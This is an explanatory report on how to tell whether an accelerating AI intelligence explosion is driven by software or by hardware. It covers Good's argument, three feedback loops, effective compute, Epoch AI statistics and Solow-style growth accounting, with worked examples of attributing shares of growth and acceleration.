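# Software-driven and hardware-driven intelligence explosions: how to attribute acceleration when both improve together

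## What software-driven and hardware-driven intelligence explosions are

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as years of advances compressed into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for a mathematical extreme in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. The looser definition is more useful for interpreting real data.

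AI can improve through software or through added computing power, usually called compute. Software here covers every source of progress other than added compute: algorithms, data, training methods, the tools around a model, and the way a model uses compute at run time. Compute is the number of chips multiplied by what each chip delivers. In a software-driven explosion, AI would write better software for its successors, and the existing chips would be enough. In a hardware-driven explosion, AI would also have to improve the chips or build more of them. AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and they also help design chips, as Chan and colleagues note. Because both are happening at once, it will not be obvious which is responsible if progress speeds up, or whether either is.

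### Good's argument, and why a loop need not explode

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The philosopher David Chalmers spells out the intermediate steps in *The Singularity* (2010). If people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, he reasons, that machine can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. Since people designed the machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

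The word "machine" in this argument covers both programs and circuits, though Good knew the two were separable. Good (1962) had already credited faster progress in draughts-playing and theorem-proving programs both to better computers and to better programming techniques, "especially the latter". In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff presented a version of the argument based on hardware alone. Ord (2026) retells it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starting with computing speed that doubles every two years. If AI systems run the research behind those doublings, each doubling also doubles the speed of the researchers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after takes six months, and so on, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and regards it as logically independent of Good's explosion, meaning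 that either could happen without the other.

"Unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find, or if some input that AI cannot supply holds the loop back. Solomonoff's series assumes that every doubling of speed takes the same amount of research. If each doubling instead takes twice as much research as the one before, researchers who are twice as fast face twice the work, and every doubling takes two years. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, the doublings take two years, then three, then four and a half. Progress then slows down, even though AI does all the research and keeps getting faster.

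Chip research is getting harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They estimate that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, because research productivity in the field has fallen by about 6.8 per cent a year. Density kept growing at a steady rate of about 35 per cent a year only because the industry kept adding researchers. But the eighteenfold rise in researchers is small compared with the growth in density, which doubled roughly twenty times over the same decades, or about a millionfold. The estimate shows that returns diminish, but not whether they diminish fast enough to stop a loop in which better chips also mean more and faster researchers.

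### Three loops and three explosions

Good's single loop becomes three in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill.

In the software loop, AI takes over the work of the technical staff at AI developers. It finds better algorithms, produces training data and improves models after their main training run. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Improvements made after that training take much less time. Ord mentions an even shorter loop, in which an AI agent takes seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the program that wraps around a model and directs its work. He expects loops like that to stop producing gains quickly, since the model inside the scaffold stays the same.

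In the chip technology loop, AI does the semiconductor industry's research and design work at NVIDIA, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The same factories then produce better chips. Each cycle takes many months, because manufacturers have to fit the new technology into their factories and then print a stock of new chips. The time varies widely with the technology being improved. A factory can often start on a new NVIDIA design without delay, but a better ASML machine has to be built and installed first. Ord thinks a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits today, would take decades.

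In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the chip factories, along with the mining and transport that supply them. This increases the number of chips. Each cycle takes years because it includes building new factories.

| Loop | What AI does | What grows | Time for one turn | Explosions it takes part in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The work of AI researchers and engineers | What a given stock of chips can achieve | About three months, less for improvements after training | All three |
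| Chip technology | Research and design across the semiconductor industry | What each chip delivers | Many months | AI-technology and full-stack |
| Chip production | Building and running factories and their supply chain | The number of chips | Years | Full-stack only |

In the last column, a software explosion needs only the software loop, an AI-technology explosion also needs the chip technology loop, and a full-stack explosion needs all three. Forethought expects AI to automate software first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI developers have plenty of data about their own workflows. Chip research is also mostly thinking, but its tasks are more varied, its experiments are physical, and much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at companies that do not develop AI. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed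 slowly.

This list has no hardware-only explosion because AI will have been improving software for a while before it improves chips on any scale, and the software loop continues when the other loops join it. In practice, calling an explosion "hardware-driven" means that the software loop would have been too weak by itself and that better or more numerous chips made up the difference. A graph of rising capabilities can't confirm this, because it doesn't show what would have happened without those chips.

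The graph would not always show when a software explosion gives way to one that draws on hardware. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, the software explosion fades after about a thousandfold gain and the hardware one starts slowly some time later, so an observer could roughly date the change. In another, the software explosion goes much further and shortens the delays in chip research and factory building so much that the hardware loops take hold before software progress visibly slows, and the curve rises without a kink.

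### Effective compute, growth and acceleration

Comparing software with hardware takes a common unit, and the usual one is effective compute: physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so it triples when a developer can get the same result from a third of the compute. If physical compute has grown fourfold in a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, then

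4 × 3 = 12

and the developer can train as though it had twelve times last year's chips and nothing but last year's algorithms.

Compute grows through both better chips and bigger budgets. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10 because each factor is uncertain. On these figures, higher spending has expanded compute more than better chips have, a difference that is lost when the growth is attributed simply to "hardware".

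Acceleration is a rise in the growth rate, so a quantity can grow very fast without accelerating. Effective compute that goes up twelvefold every year reaches 1,728 times its starting level after three years, but its growth rate has not changed. Ord's example of acceleration is a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. Neither growth nor acceleration reliably shows whether there is a feedback loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, observes that rapid progress can happen without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible.

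Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale of measurement. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a fairly steady rate, which looks like linear progress. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so the same history is also exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord warns that general measures of AI progress have the same problem, since a curve can bend upwards on one reasonable scale and downwards on another. A claim that AI progress accelerated therefore needs to specify the measure.

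Growth and acceleration can also have different causes. Chalmers has a toy example that combines the two old arguments. A machine works for two years of its own time and produces a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, the successor does the same, and infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years. If the machines gained only intelligence, it would rise by a steady 10 per cent every two years. Speed gains alone would make them ever faster but no more intelligent. The growth in intelligence therefore comes from better design and the acceleration from faster processors, and runaway intelligence needs both. The part of a joint gain that neither improvement would have produced alone is their interaction, and attributing all of it to one of them would be arbitrary.

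An elasticity measures how strongly one step in a loop affects the next. It is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. As an invented example, suppose that 1 per cent more compute makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and that AI which is 1 per cent more capable adds 0.4 per cent to the pace at which compute improves. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so 1 per cent more compute raises the pace of improvement by 0.2 per cent. If nothing else raised the pace, the loop would have to raise it by the full 1 per cent to keep compute's growth rate from falling. If any elasticity in the loop is zero, the loop's strength is also zero.

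A feedback loop can therefore exist but be far too weak to cause runaway progress. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or purchased compute. Weak loops can add up, however. In the model from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns.

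### Four meanings of "hardware drove it"

Suppose that AI progress speeds up and somebody says that hardware drove it. The sentence could mean any of these:

- More compute contributed to the growth.
- The growth of compute itself sped up.
- AI caused that rise in the growth of compute.
- The gain came back round: the added compute produced better AI, which then improved the design or production of the next chips.

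Only the last is hardware feedback. The others are compatible with it, but also with AI having no role in chip design.

Suppose a developer raises money from investors and spends it on standard chips. Its compute triples in the first year and grows fivefold in the second, while its algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Effective compute therefore grows ninefold and then fifteenfold. Compute contributed to growth in both years, and because efficiency grew at a constant rate, all of the acceleration came from compute. But AI had no part in the extra compute, since investors paid for it and human engineers designed the chips. The purchase also won't improve next year's chips. "Hardware drove it" is therefore true if it means that compute contributed to growth or that compute growth sped up, but false if it means that AI produced the extra compute or that the extra compute led to better chips.

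The case is less clear if the money comes from customers. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which in turn make AI better. Through this economic feedback, AI causes compute to grow faster by funding it, but the chips may be exactly the ones that human engineers would have designed anyway. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this feedback already operates inside AI companies. In their model, it could sustain an acceleration on its own if it were strong enough, so a surge driven entirely by compute could happen without AI improving any chips.

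Popular accounts often conflate using AI revenue to buy more chips with using AI to speed up chip production. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes chips generating revenue that pays for more chips, and calls this the "chip hardware-driven feedback loop". The same passage also describes AI workers speeding up chip production, which would be hardware feedback. A reader who used one name for both would count every profitable year at an AI company as evidence that AI is improving hardware.

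AI can also improve a chip without starting a loop. Suppose an AI system finds a circuit layout that makes the next chip 20 per cent faster, and compute grows faster than usual while the new chips ship. AI's engineering work caused that rise, but there is no feedback if the extra compute goes to serving customers and the following chip comes out of the same design process with the same tools. Feedback requires the extra compute to make a later AI system better at chip work, and that system to improve a later chip. Because of the delays in the chip technology loop, the second improvement would arrive many months after the first at the earliest.

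### What turns on the answer

How much warning an acceleration would give depends partly on whether software or hardware drives it. Chan and colleagues stress that a developer can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately, while hardware improvements typically take years of manufacturing and construction. A software explosion could therefore start suddenly, while one that depended on new factories would probably be visible for some time beforehand, though AI might also shorten manufacturing and construction times.

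The type of explosion also affects how many parties can influence it. Forethought expects whoever owns the existing chips and the best algorithms to control a software explosion, most likely in the United States, with power perhaps concentrated in a single company. An AI-technology explosion would give indirect influence to the owners of the semiconductor supply chain, which runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would also involve mining, construction and energy, and therefore countries that can expand their industry fast, such as China and the Gulf states.

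Delays in chip production would delay an intelligence explosion that depends on new chips. A software-driven explosion might need only the chips already installed, depending on how much compute its experiments require. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They call the evidence for this requirement mixed, because small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, yet researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones. If small experiments are enough, a government that mistook a software-driven surge for a hardware-driven one might cut off the supply of new chips to slow it, but the surge could continue in existing data centres.

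## Separating hardware from software and measuring each

Dividing the credit for an acceleration between hardware and software requires measuring each separately. If a gain is counted under both, or under neither, the resulting shares will be wrong.

### What to record

The effective compute behind a developer's training runs in a given year is the product of five quantities:

effective compute = number of chips × peak performance per chip × utilisation × training's share × algorithmic efficiency

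Peak performance is the number of operations a chip could carry out each second if it never had to wait for data. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak the chip reaches in real work. Training's share is the fraction of the developer's compute that goes into training, rather than into research experiments or running finished models (inference). The accounts also need chip prices, to separate a bigger budget from better value for money, and a capability index, which is a single score for how good the resulting models are.

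Suppose a developer doubles its chip count and moves to a chip with twice the peak performance, so its peak capacity quadruples. Better code raises utilisation from 30 to 36 per cent. Because the developer has more customers to serve, the share of compute used for training falls from 40 to 20 per cent. Training compute then grows by a factor of 4 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 2.4. If algorithmic efficiency triples, effective compute grows 7.2-fold. An outsider who knew only about the chips would divide 7.2 by 4 and conclude that algorithmic efficiency had grown 1.8-fold, when it had tripled.

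This mistake is easy to make because researchers usually calculate algorithmic efficiency as what is left after accounting for compute, so errors in measuring compute become errors in the software estimate. Outsiders know least about utilisation and how compute is split between uses. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has begun to estimate the split for five leading developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Cunningham and colleagues count the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies among the biggest unknowns, along with how the companies divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running models. They think companies could feasibly publish both.

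### Gains that fall on the line

We can classify most improvements as software if the gain would also have appeared on last year's chips, and as hardware otherwise. This rule counts a better training algorithm as software and a chip with more transistors as hardware. But it is misleading for gains that need a new chip and new software together.

Low-precision number formats are the clearest case. A chip stores each number in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits, and it can carry out roughly twice as many 8-bit multiplications a second as 16-bit ones if it has circuits for them. The coarser rounding can ruin a training run, though. Developers need new training methods that rescale numbers to fit the narrow format and keep the most sensitive steps at higher precision. In this invented example, the figures are training operations per second:

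| | Old 16-bit method | New 8-bit method |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's chip, without 8-bit circuits | 100 | 100 |
| This year's chip, with 8-bit circuits | 120 | 240 |

The total gain is 2.4-fold. The new method gives no gain on last year's chip, so the rule assigns the whole 2.4 to hardware. The opposite rule credits hardware only with the gain that would appear with last year's software, which is a factor of 1.2, and assigns the remaining factor of 2 to software. Neither rule is wrong, but each assigns the joint part of the gain to one side. It is better to fill in all four cells and record 1.2 for hardware, 1 for software and 2 for their interaction.

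The units used in published statistics involve the same choice. For its price estimates, Epoch AI measures chip performance in bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Last year's chip in the example would score 100 × 16 = 1,600. This year's would score 1,920 with either 16-bit numbers (120 × 16) or 8-bit numbers (240 × 8). The hardware gain would therefore be 1.2-fold, and the doubling from narrower numbers would count as software progress. An analyst who counted plain operations would record a 2.4-fold hardware gain and no software gain from the same chips and training runs. The choice matters in practice because the raw speed of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, has risen by only about 20 per cent a year according to Epoch AI, with further gains from low-precision formats and from tensor cores, which are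 circuits specialised for the matrix arithmetic in AI models.

Faster low-level code is easier to classify, but it is also easy to count its gains in the wrong category. FlashAttention (2022) speeds up attention, the step in which a language model relates each piece of a text to the others. Ordinary code writes a very large intermediate table to the chip's main memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention never stores the whole table. It works through it in blocks small enough to fit in the fast memory next to the processing circuits. It does slightly more arithmetic but finishes sooner because the chip spends less time waiting for data. The original version counts as software because it ran on chips that developers already owned.

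Suppose such code raises a developer's utilisation from 30 to 45 per cent. If the accounts measure compute at peak, compute is unchanged and software has improved 1.5-fold. But estimates of training compute usually count the operations a training run actually performed. By that measure, the developer has 1.5 times as much compute and no better algorithms, so the gain from code looks like a gain from chips. Recording utilisation separately, and crediting it to software when it rises on unchanged chips, prevents this error. The distinction also matters for feedback. When AI writes the faster code, as Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve has done, the gain is part of the software feedback loop, even though the chips seem to have sped up. Later versions of FlashAttention use features that only newer chips have, so attributing their gains requires the four-cell comparison.

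Chips and models that engineers design for each other also produce a larger gain together than their separate gains multiplied. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parts of the network work on each piece of text. This saves arithmetic but requires the chips to exchange data quickly, so the design gains more from a machine with fast links between its chips. Suppose the new model is 1.5 times as efficient as the old one on old machines, the old model runs 1.6 times as fast on new machines, and the new model on new machines achieves 3.6 times the original output. The separate gains multiply to 2.4, which leaves an interaction of 1.5. Under the last-year's-chips rule, software would be credited with 1.5 and hardware with 2.4, so hardware gets the larger share. Under the last-year's-software rule, hardware would be credited with 1.6 and software with 2.25, so software does.

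Sometimes the new model can't be tested on the old machine because it doesn't fit in memory. An analyst can test a smaller version, though it may behave differently. Without such a test, the analyst can only report the combined gain, not how much came from hardware and how much from software. Crediting the whole gain to hardware because the old chips couldn't run the model would assume, without evidence, that the software contributed nothing.

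### How fast compute and hardware quality are growing

Most of the public estimates come from Epoch AI. The table combines Epoch's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November, with Epoch's data on chip sales.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing capacity of AI chips | 3.3× | 2022 |
| New capacity sold each quarter | 2.5× | 2024 |
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× | 2020 |
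| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 2023 |

Epoch AI estimates capacity by estimating each chip's quarterly sales and converting them into a common unit, the NVIDIA H100. For example, NVIDIA sold an estimated 226,000 or so of its older A100 chips in the second quarter of 2022, which count as 71,000 H100s. The conversion uses each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains. The capacity estimate includes chips that have been sold but aren't running yet.

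The first two rows differ because one describes a stock and the other a flow. Additions grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. If additions were 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 units in four successive years, the total would go from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5. It would grow by factors of 7, 3.1 and 2.7, so its growth would keep slowing after the growth of additions had settled at 2.5. In Epoch AI's figures for 2025, the stock also grew faster than additions, tripling while additions grew 2.7-fold. An analyst who compared one year's stock with another year's flow could find an acceleration or a slowdown that never happened. Epoch AI sees some evidence that additions have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations.

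Training compute has grown faster than either. Epoch's figure of fivefold growth a year describes the leading models and combines more chips, better chips and longer training runs, which add compute without new chips. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, so each dollar must have bought about 5 ÷ 3.5 = 1.4 times as much compute as the year before. Most of the growth in training compute therefore came from higher spending.

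That 1.4 is close to Epoch's direct estimate that hardware quality improves by 49 per cent a year (90 per cent interval 36 to 66). An earlier figure from an Epoch AI database was a 30 per cent improvement in leading chips. For the newer figure, Epoch adds up the peak performance of all the chips sold in each quarter and divides by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. The result is the performance a typical dollar bought, which can differ a lot from what the best chip offered.

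Performance per dollar also rises in spurts. It grew by only 6 per cent a year between early 2023 and mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Someone looking only at 2024 and 2025 would see a sharp acceleration in hardware quality, though the cause was an ordinary product change.

Some of the rise in performance per dollar has nothing to do with engineering. In Epoch's data the H100 delivered 25 per cent more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, although the chip had not changed. Its price had fallen from $30,000 to $26,000, and inflation accounts for the rest. Profit margins also affect performance per dollar. Epoch prices NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay, but Google's and Amazon's at roughly what those companies pay to procure them, because the companies mostly use the chips themselves or rent them out.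 At the end of 2025 Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, and NVIDIA's GB300 only 2.3 times. If purchases shifted from NVIDIA to Google, average performance per dollar would jump without any chip getting better. The accounts should therefore list performance per chip and price separately, and use their ratio only for questions about budgets.

Peak arithmetic speed also leaves out much of what makes a chip useful. AI agents rely heavily on memory and on communication between chips, and Epoch AI built an Inference Performance Index in 2026 to account for both. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. An analyst who counted only 8-bit operations would mistake the difference, a factor of almost 1.8, for better software.

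### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

Measuring algorithmic efficiency means comparing models of equal capability, which requires a scale of capability. A single benchmark makes a poor scale because old models score close to zero on a hard test and new ones close to 100 per cent on an easy test, so the scores don't show how far apart the models are. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and first fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

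The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It then predicts every score from

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 per cent, and a model two units above it 88 per cent. The second unit adds fewer percentage points, but the method treats both as equal steps in capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided that other models link their tests.

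The unit is arbitrary, because doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The published ECI values are these numbers rescaled and shifted to make them easier to read.

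Ho and colleagues checked the scale against time horizons, which measure the length of tasks, in human working time, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Capability estimates predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Reducing capability to one number hides some of the models' particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test with images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

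The best reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate for models without reasoning at 6. The ratio of these rates doesn't depend on the index's arbitrary unit, but it does depend on the spacing between models' scores, which the choice of benchmarks can distort without changing the ranking. Zhu (2026) found the same problem with a similar index of model quality in *The Price of Intelligence*. Removing benchmarks that may have leaked into training data left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but changed the estimated yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices, which was 0.73 log points, by 0.49.

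Even a perfect capability index would measure only the output of AI development. A larger training run and a better algorithm both raise a model's ECI. Reasoning is a software technique that also uses more compute per answer, and the index doesn't separate the effect of the technique from that of the extra compute. Ho and colleagues show that their method can detect a rapid acceleration, but an analyst would need the accounts of inputs to explain it.

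### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ

Estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from about 2.5-fold to 10-fold. At the low end, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. A widely used 2024 estimate, from work also led by Anson Ho, is 2.83-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, or 22,000-fold in total, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3-fold a year. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post that compares such figures. The capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives about 10-fold.

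The estimates near 3 support each other less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The GPT-2 figure and the 2024 estimate concern the compute needed to train a model, while *The Price of Progress* starts from the cost of running one. These can move in opposite directions. If a developer trains a small model for much longer than usual, training takes more compute but every answer is cheaper afterwards, so training efficiency falls while running efficiency rises.

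The estimates also depend on how performance is measured. Matching GPT-2 at predicting text is a low, fixed target, and meeting it is little evidence of whether a model can solve a mathematics problem. Cunningham and colleagues accept that a fuller account would cover such abilities. A capability index does cover them, so it also reflects better training data and training after the main run, including training in reasoning. This probably explains part of the gap between 3 and 10, in which case both figures could be correct measurements of different things. But the estimate of 10 is also weaker evidence, and Ho and colleagues themselves call it "quite unreliable".

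The choice of starting point can change the result just as much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares a modern mixture-of-experts model with the LSTM (the dominant design in language modelling before 2017), an early version of the Transformer that replaced it, and a more recent Transformer. The annual rate of improvement varies dramatically with the starting point, partly because an older design leaves more progress to count and partly because some gains grow with compute, which makes them hard to attribute to software alone.

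The compute used in leading training runs grows about fivefold each year. That is faster than software progress if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but much slower if efficiency grows tenfold. Over three years, those two rates would produce software gains of 27-fold and 1,000-fold. For attribution, a range of efficiency rates is therefore safer than a single rate, and the efficiency estimate should cover the same activity, training or running models, as the compute figure it is compared with.

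### Why falling prices cannot settle the question

Prices seem to avoid these difficulties, since anyone can look them up. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. It fell by 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. An OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Cheaper chips alone cannot explain the decline, which is about six times as fast as the fall in the price of compute.

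But the cost of an answer is itself a product:

price of an answer = compute used × cost of each unit of compute × mark-up

Better software reduces the first term and better chips reduce the second. The mark-up is the ratio of price to cost, and it depends on competition and on how much money investors are willing to lose. Suppose compute gets 1.5 times cheaper in a year. If software triples efficiency and mark-ups shrink by a factor of 2.9, the price falls 13-fold. The price also falls 13-fold if mark-ups stay the same and software improves efficiency 8.7-fold, which is almost three times as much software progress.

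Mark-ups probably change over time. The 13-fold figure averages a decline that begins at a rate of 75-fold a year, when models first reach a level of performance, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. In a comment on their article, Nils Lehr raised the opposite possibility, that AI companies sell at a loss and investors pay for part of the fall in prices. *The Price of Progress* tries to remove the effects of pricing. It finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls between 5-fold and 10-fold a year, then looks only at open models, which many competing companies can offer, and divides by the fall in hardware prices. This leaves about 3-fold a year for software.

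Even the size of the decline depends on which price is measured. The 13-fold figure tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score, which only the most price-conscious buyer would use. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how list prices change for constant capability, speed and other features, giving more weight to the most-used models. It finds that this price falls by about 70 per cent a year, a factor of 3.3. The decline comes from new versions that offer more for the same money, while versions already on the market hardly get cheaper. The average price that buyers pay falls by just 17 per cent a year, because they keep moving to different models. Zhu finds that quality-adjusted prices roughly halve each year, but that the price of a completed task has stopped falling because reasoning models use more text per task, which offsets the lower price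 of text.

None of these series includes data on hardware. If the yearly price decline went from 13-fold to 26-fold, the cause could be a price war, a cheaper chip or a better small model, and the price lists would look the same in each case. To tell these causes apart, we would need to know how many chip-hours each answer took, the type of chip and what an hour on it cost the company.

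## Dividing growth and acceleration into shares

Most estimates of AI software progress use a method that economists have long used to divide growth between its sources. An economy's output can grow because it uses more labour and machinery, or because it gets more out of each hour and each machine. Statisticians can count hours and machines, but they can't measure technology directly. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow showed how to infer its contribution by calculating how much growth the added labour and machinery account for and attributing the rest to technology. For AI, researchers calculate how much progress the added compute accounts for and attribute the rest to software.

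### Solow's residual

Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, sets out the derivation. Output Q depends on capital K, labour L and a level of technology A, which multiplies whatever the two inputs produce:

Q = A × F(K, L)

For small changes, output grows by the growth of A plus the growth of each input multiplied by its elasticity. Rearranging gives the residual:

growth of A = growth of Q − (capital's elasticity × growth of K) − (labour's elasticity × growth of L)

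Nobody can observe the elasticities directly, so Solow replaced them with each input's share of national income. The substitution is valid if each unit of an input is paid what the last unit adds to output. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 4 and labour by 1, and capital earns 30 per cent of income and labour the other 70. The inputs account for 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 percentage points of growth, leaving a residual of 1.1 points.

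AI has no equivalent of income shares, because the price of a chip doesn't measure how much it adds to a model's capability. Researchers have to estimate that from experiments or from past models. Suppose they find that each doubling of training compute adds 10 points to a capability index when the software stays the same. Over a year, the best models gain 36 points while training compute quadruples. The two doublings of compute account for 20 points. The other 16 come from better software, which had the same effect as 1.6 more doublings, or about a threefold increase in compute.

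This calculation estimates software's contribution without measuring it directly. The economist Moses Abramovitz called the residual a "measure of our ignorance". As Hulten explains, it includes better technology and organisation, but also measurement errors, omitted inputs and mistakes in the model. If compute in the example had actually grown fivefold rather than fourfold, it would account for 23 points, and software would have improved only 2.4-fold. If compute did quadruple but each doubling adds 9 points instead of 10, compute accounts for 18 of the 36 points and software's gain rises to fourfold. Averaging many estimates tends to cancel random errors, but not errors that always go in the same direction.

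Such errors can reverse a conclusion. According to Hulten, many early studies found that the residual was the main source of growth in output. In 1967 Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches measured labour and capital differently and concluded that these inputs accounted for almost all postwar growth in the United States. Edward Denison disputed their result. In AI, an analyst who counted chips without adjusting for their speed would attribute every improvement in hardware quality to software.

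### Shares of growth

If software improves threefold and compute grows fourfold, effective compute grows twelvefold. The factors multiply, so they can't be turned directly into percentages of the total. Logarithms solve this by turning multiplication into addition:

ln 3 + ln 4 = ln 12

1.099 + 1.386 = 2.485

Software's share is 1.099 ÷ 2.485, or 44 per cent, and compute's is 56 per cent. Counting doublings gives the same shares, since about 1.6 of the 3.6 doublings came from software and 2 came from compute.

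The 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency mentioned earlier comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compares it with a roughly millionfold increase in training compute between 2014 and 2023. Together, the two increased effective compute 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rounded figures give compute 58 per cent of the growth and algorithms 42 per cent, although a million is 45 times as large as 22,000.

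Estimates of efficiency growth vary widely, so estimates of software's share do too. With training compute growing fivefold a year, software's share is 36 per cent if efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and 59 per cent if it grows tenfold.

### Shares of an acceleration

Now suppose that in the following year software and compute each improve fivefold. Effective compute grows 25-fold, and each supplies half of that growth. But software had further to rise from its previous rate, so it supplied most of the speed-up:

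| | First year | Second year | Second ÷ first | Share of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3× | 5× | 1.67 | 70% |
| Compute | 4× | 5× | 1.25 | 30% |
| Effective compute | 12× | 25× | 2.08 | 100% |

The last column divides the logarithm of each ratio by the logarithm of 2.08. Software therefore supplied most of the acceleration, even though compute supplied half of the second year's progress. Someone who wants to know why progress sped up needs the shares of acceleration.

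That figure is also much more sensitive to error, because an acceleration is usually a small difference between two large quantities. Suppose the analyst misses part of the second year's compute and records fourfold growth instead of fivefold. The residual improvement in software is then 6.25-fold. Software's estimated share of the second year's growth rises from 50 to 57 per cent, but its estimated share of the acceleration rises from 70 to 100 per cent, since compute appears to have grown at the same rate in both years. An error that inflates measured growth by the same factor every year cancels out when the analyst compares the years. For estimating shares of the acceleration, a bad estimate of utilisation matters less than an unnoticed change in utilisation.

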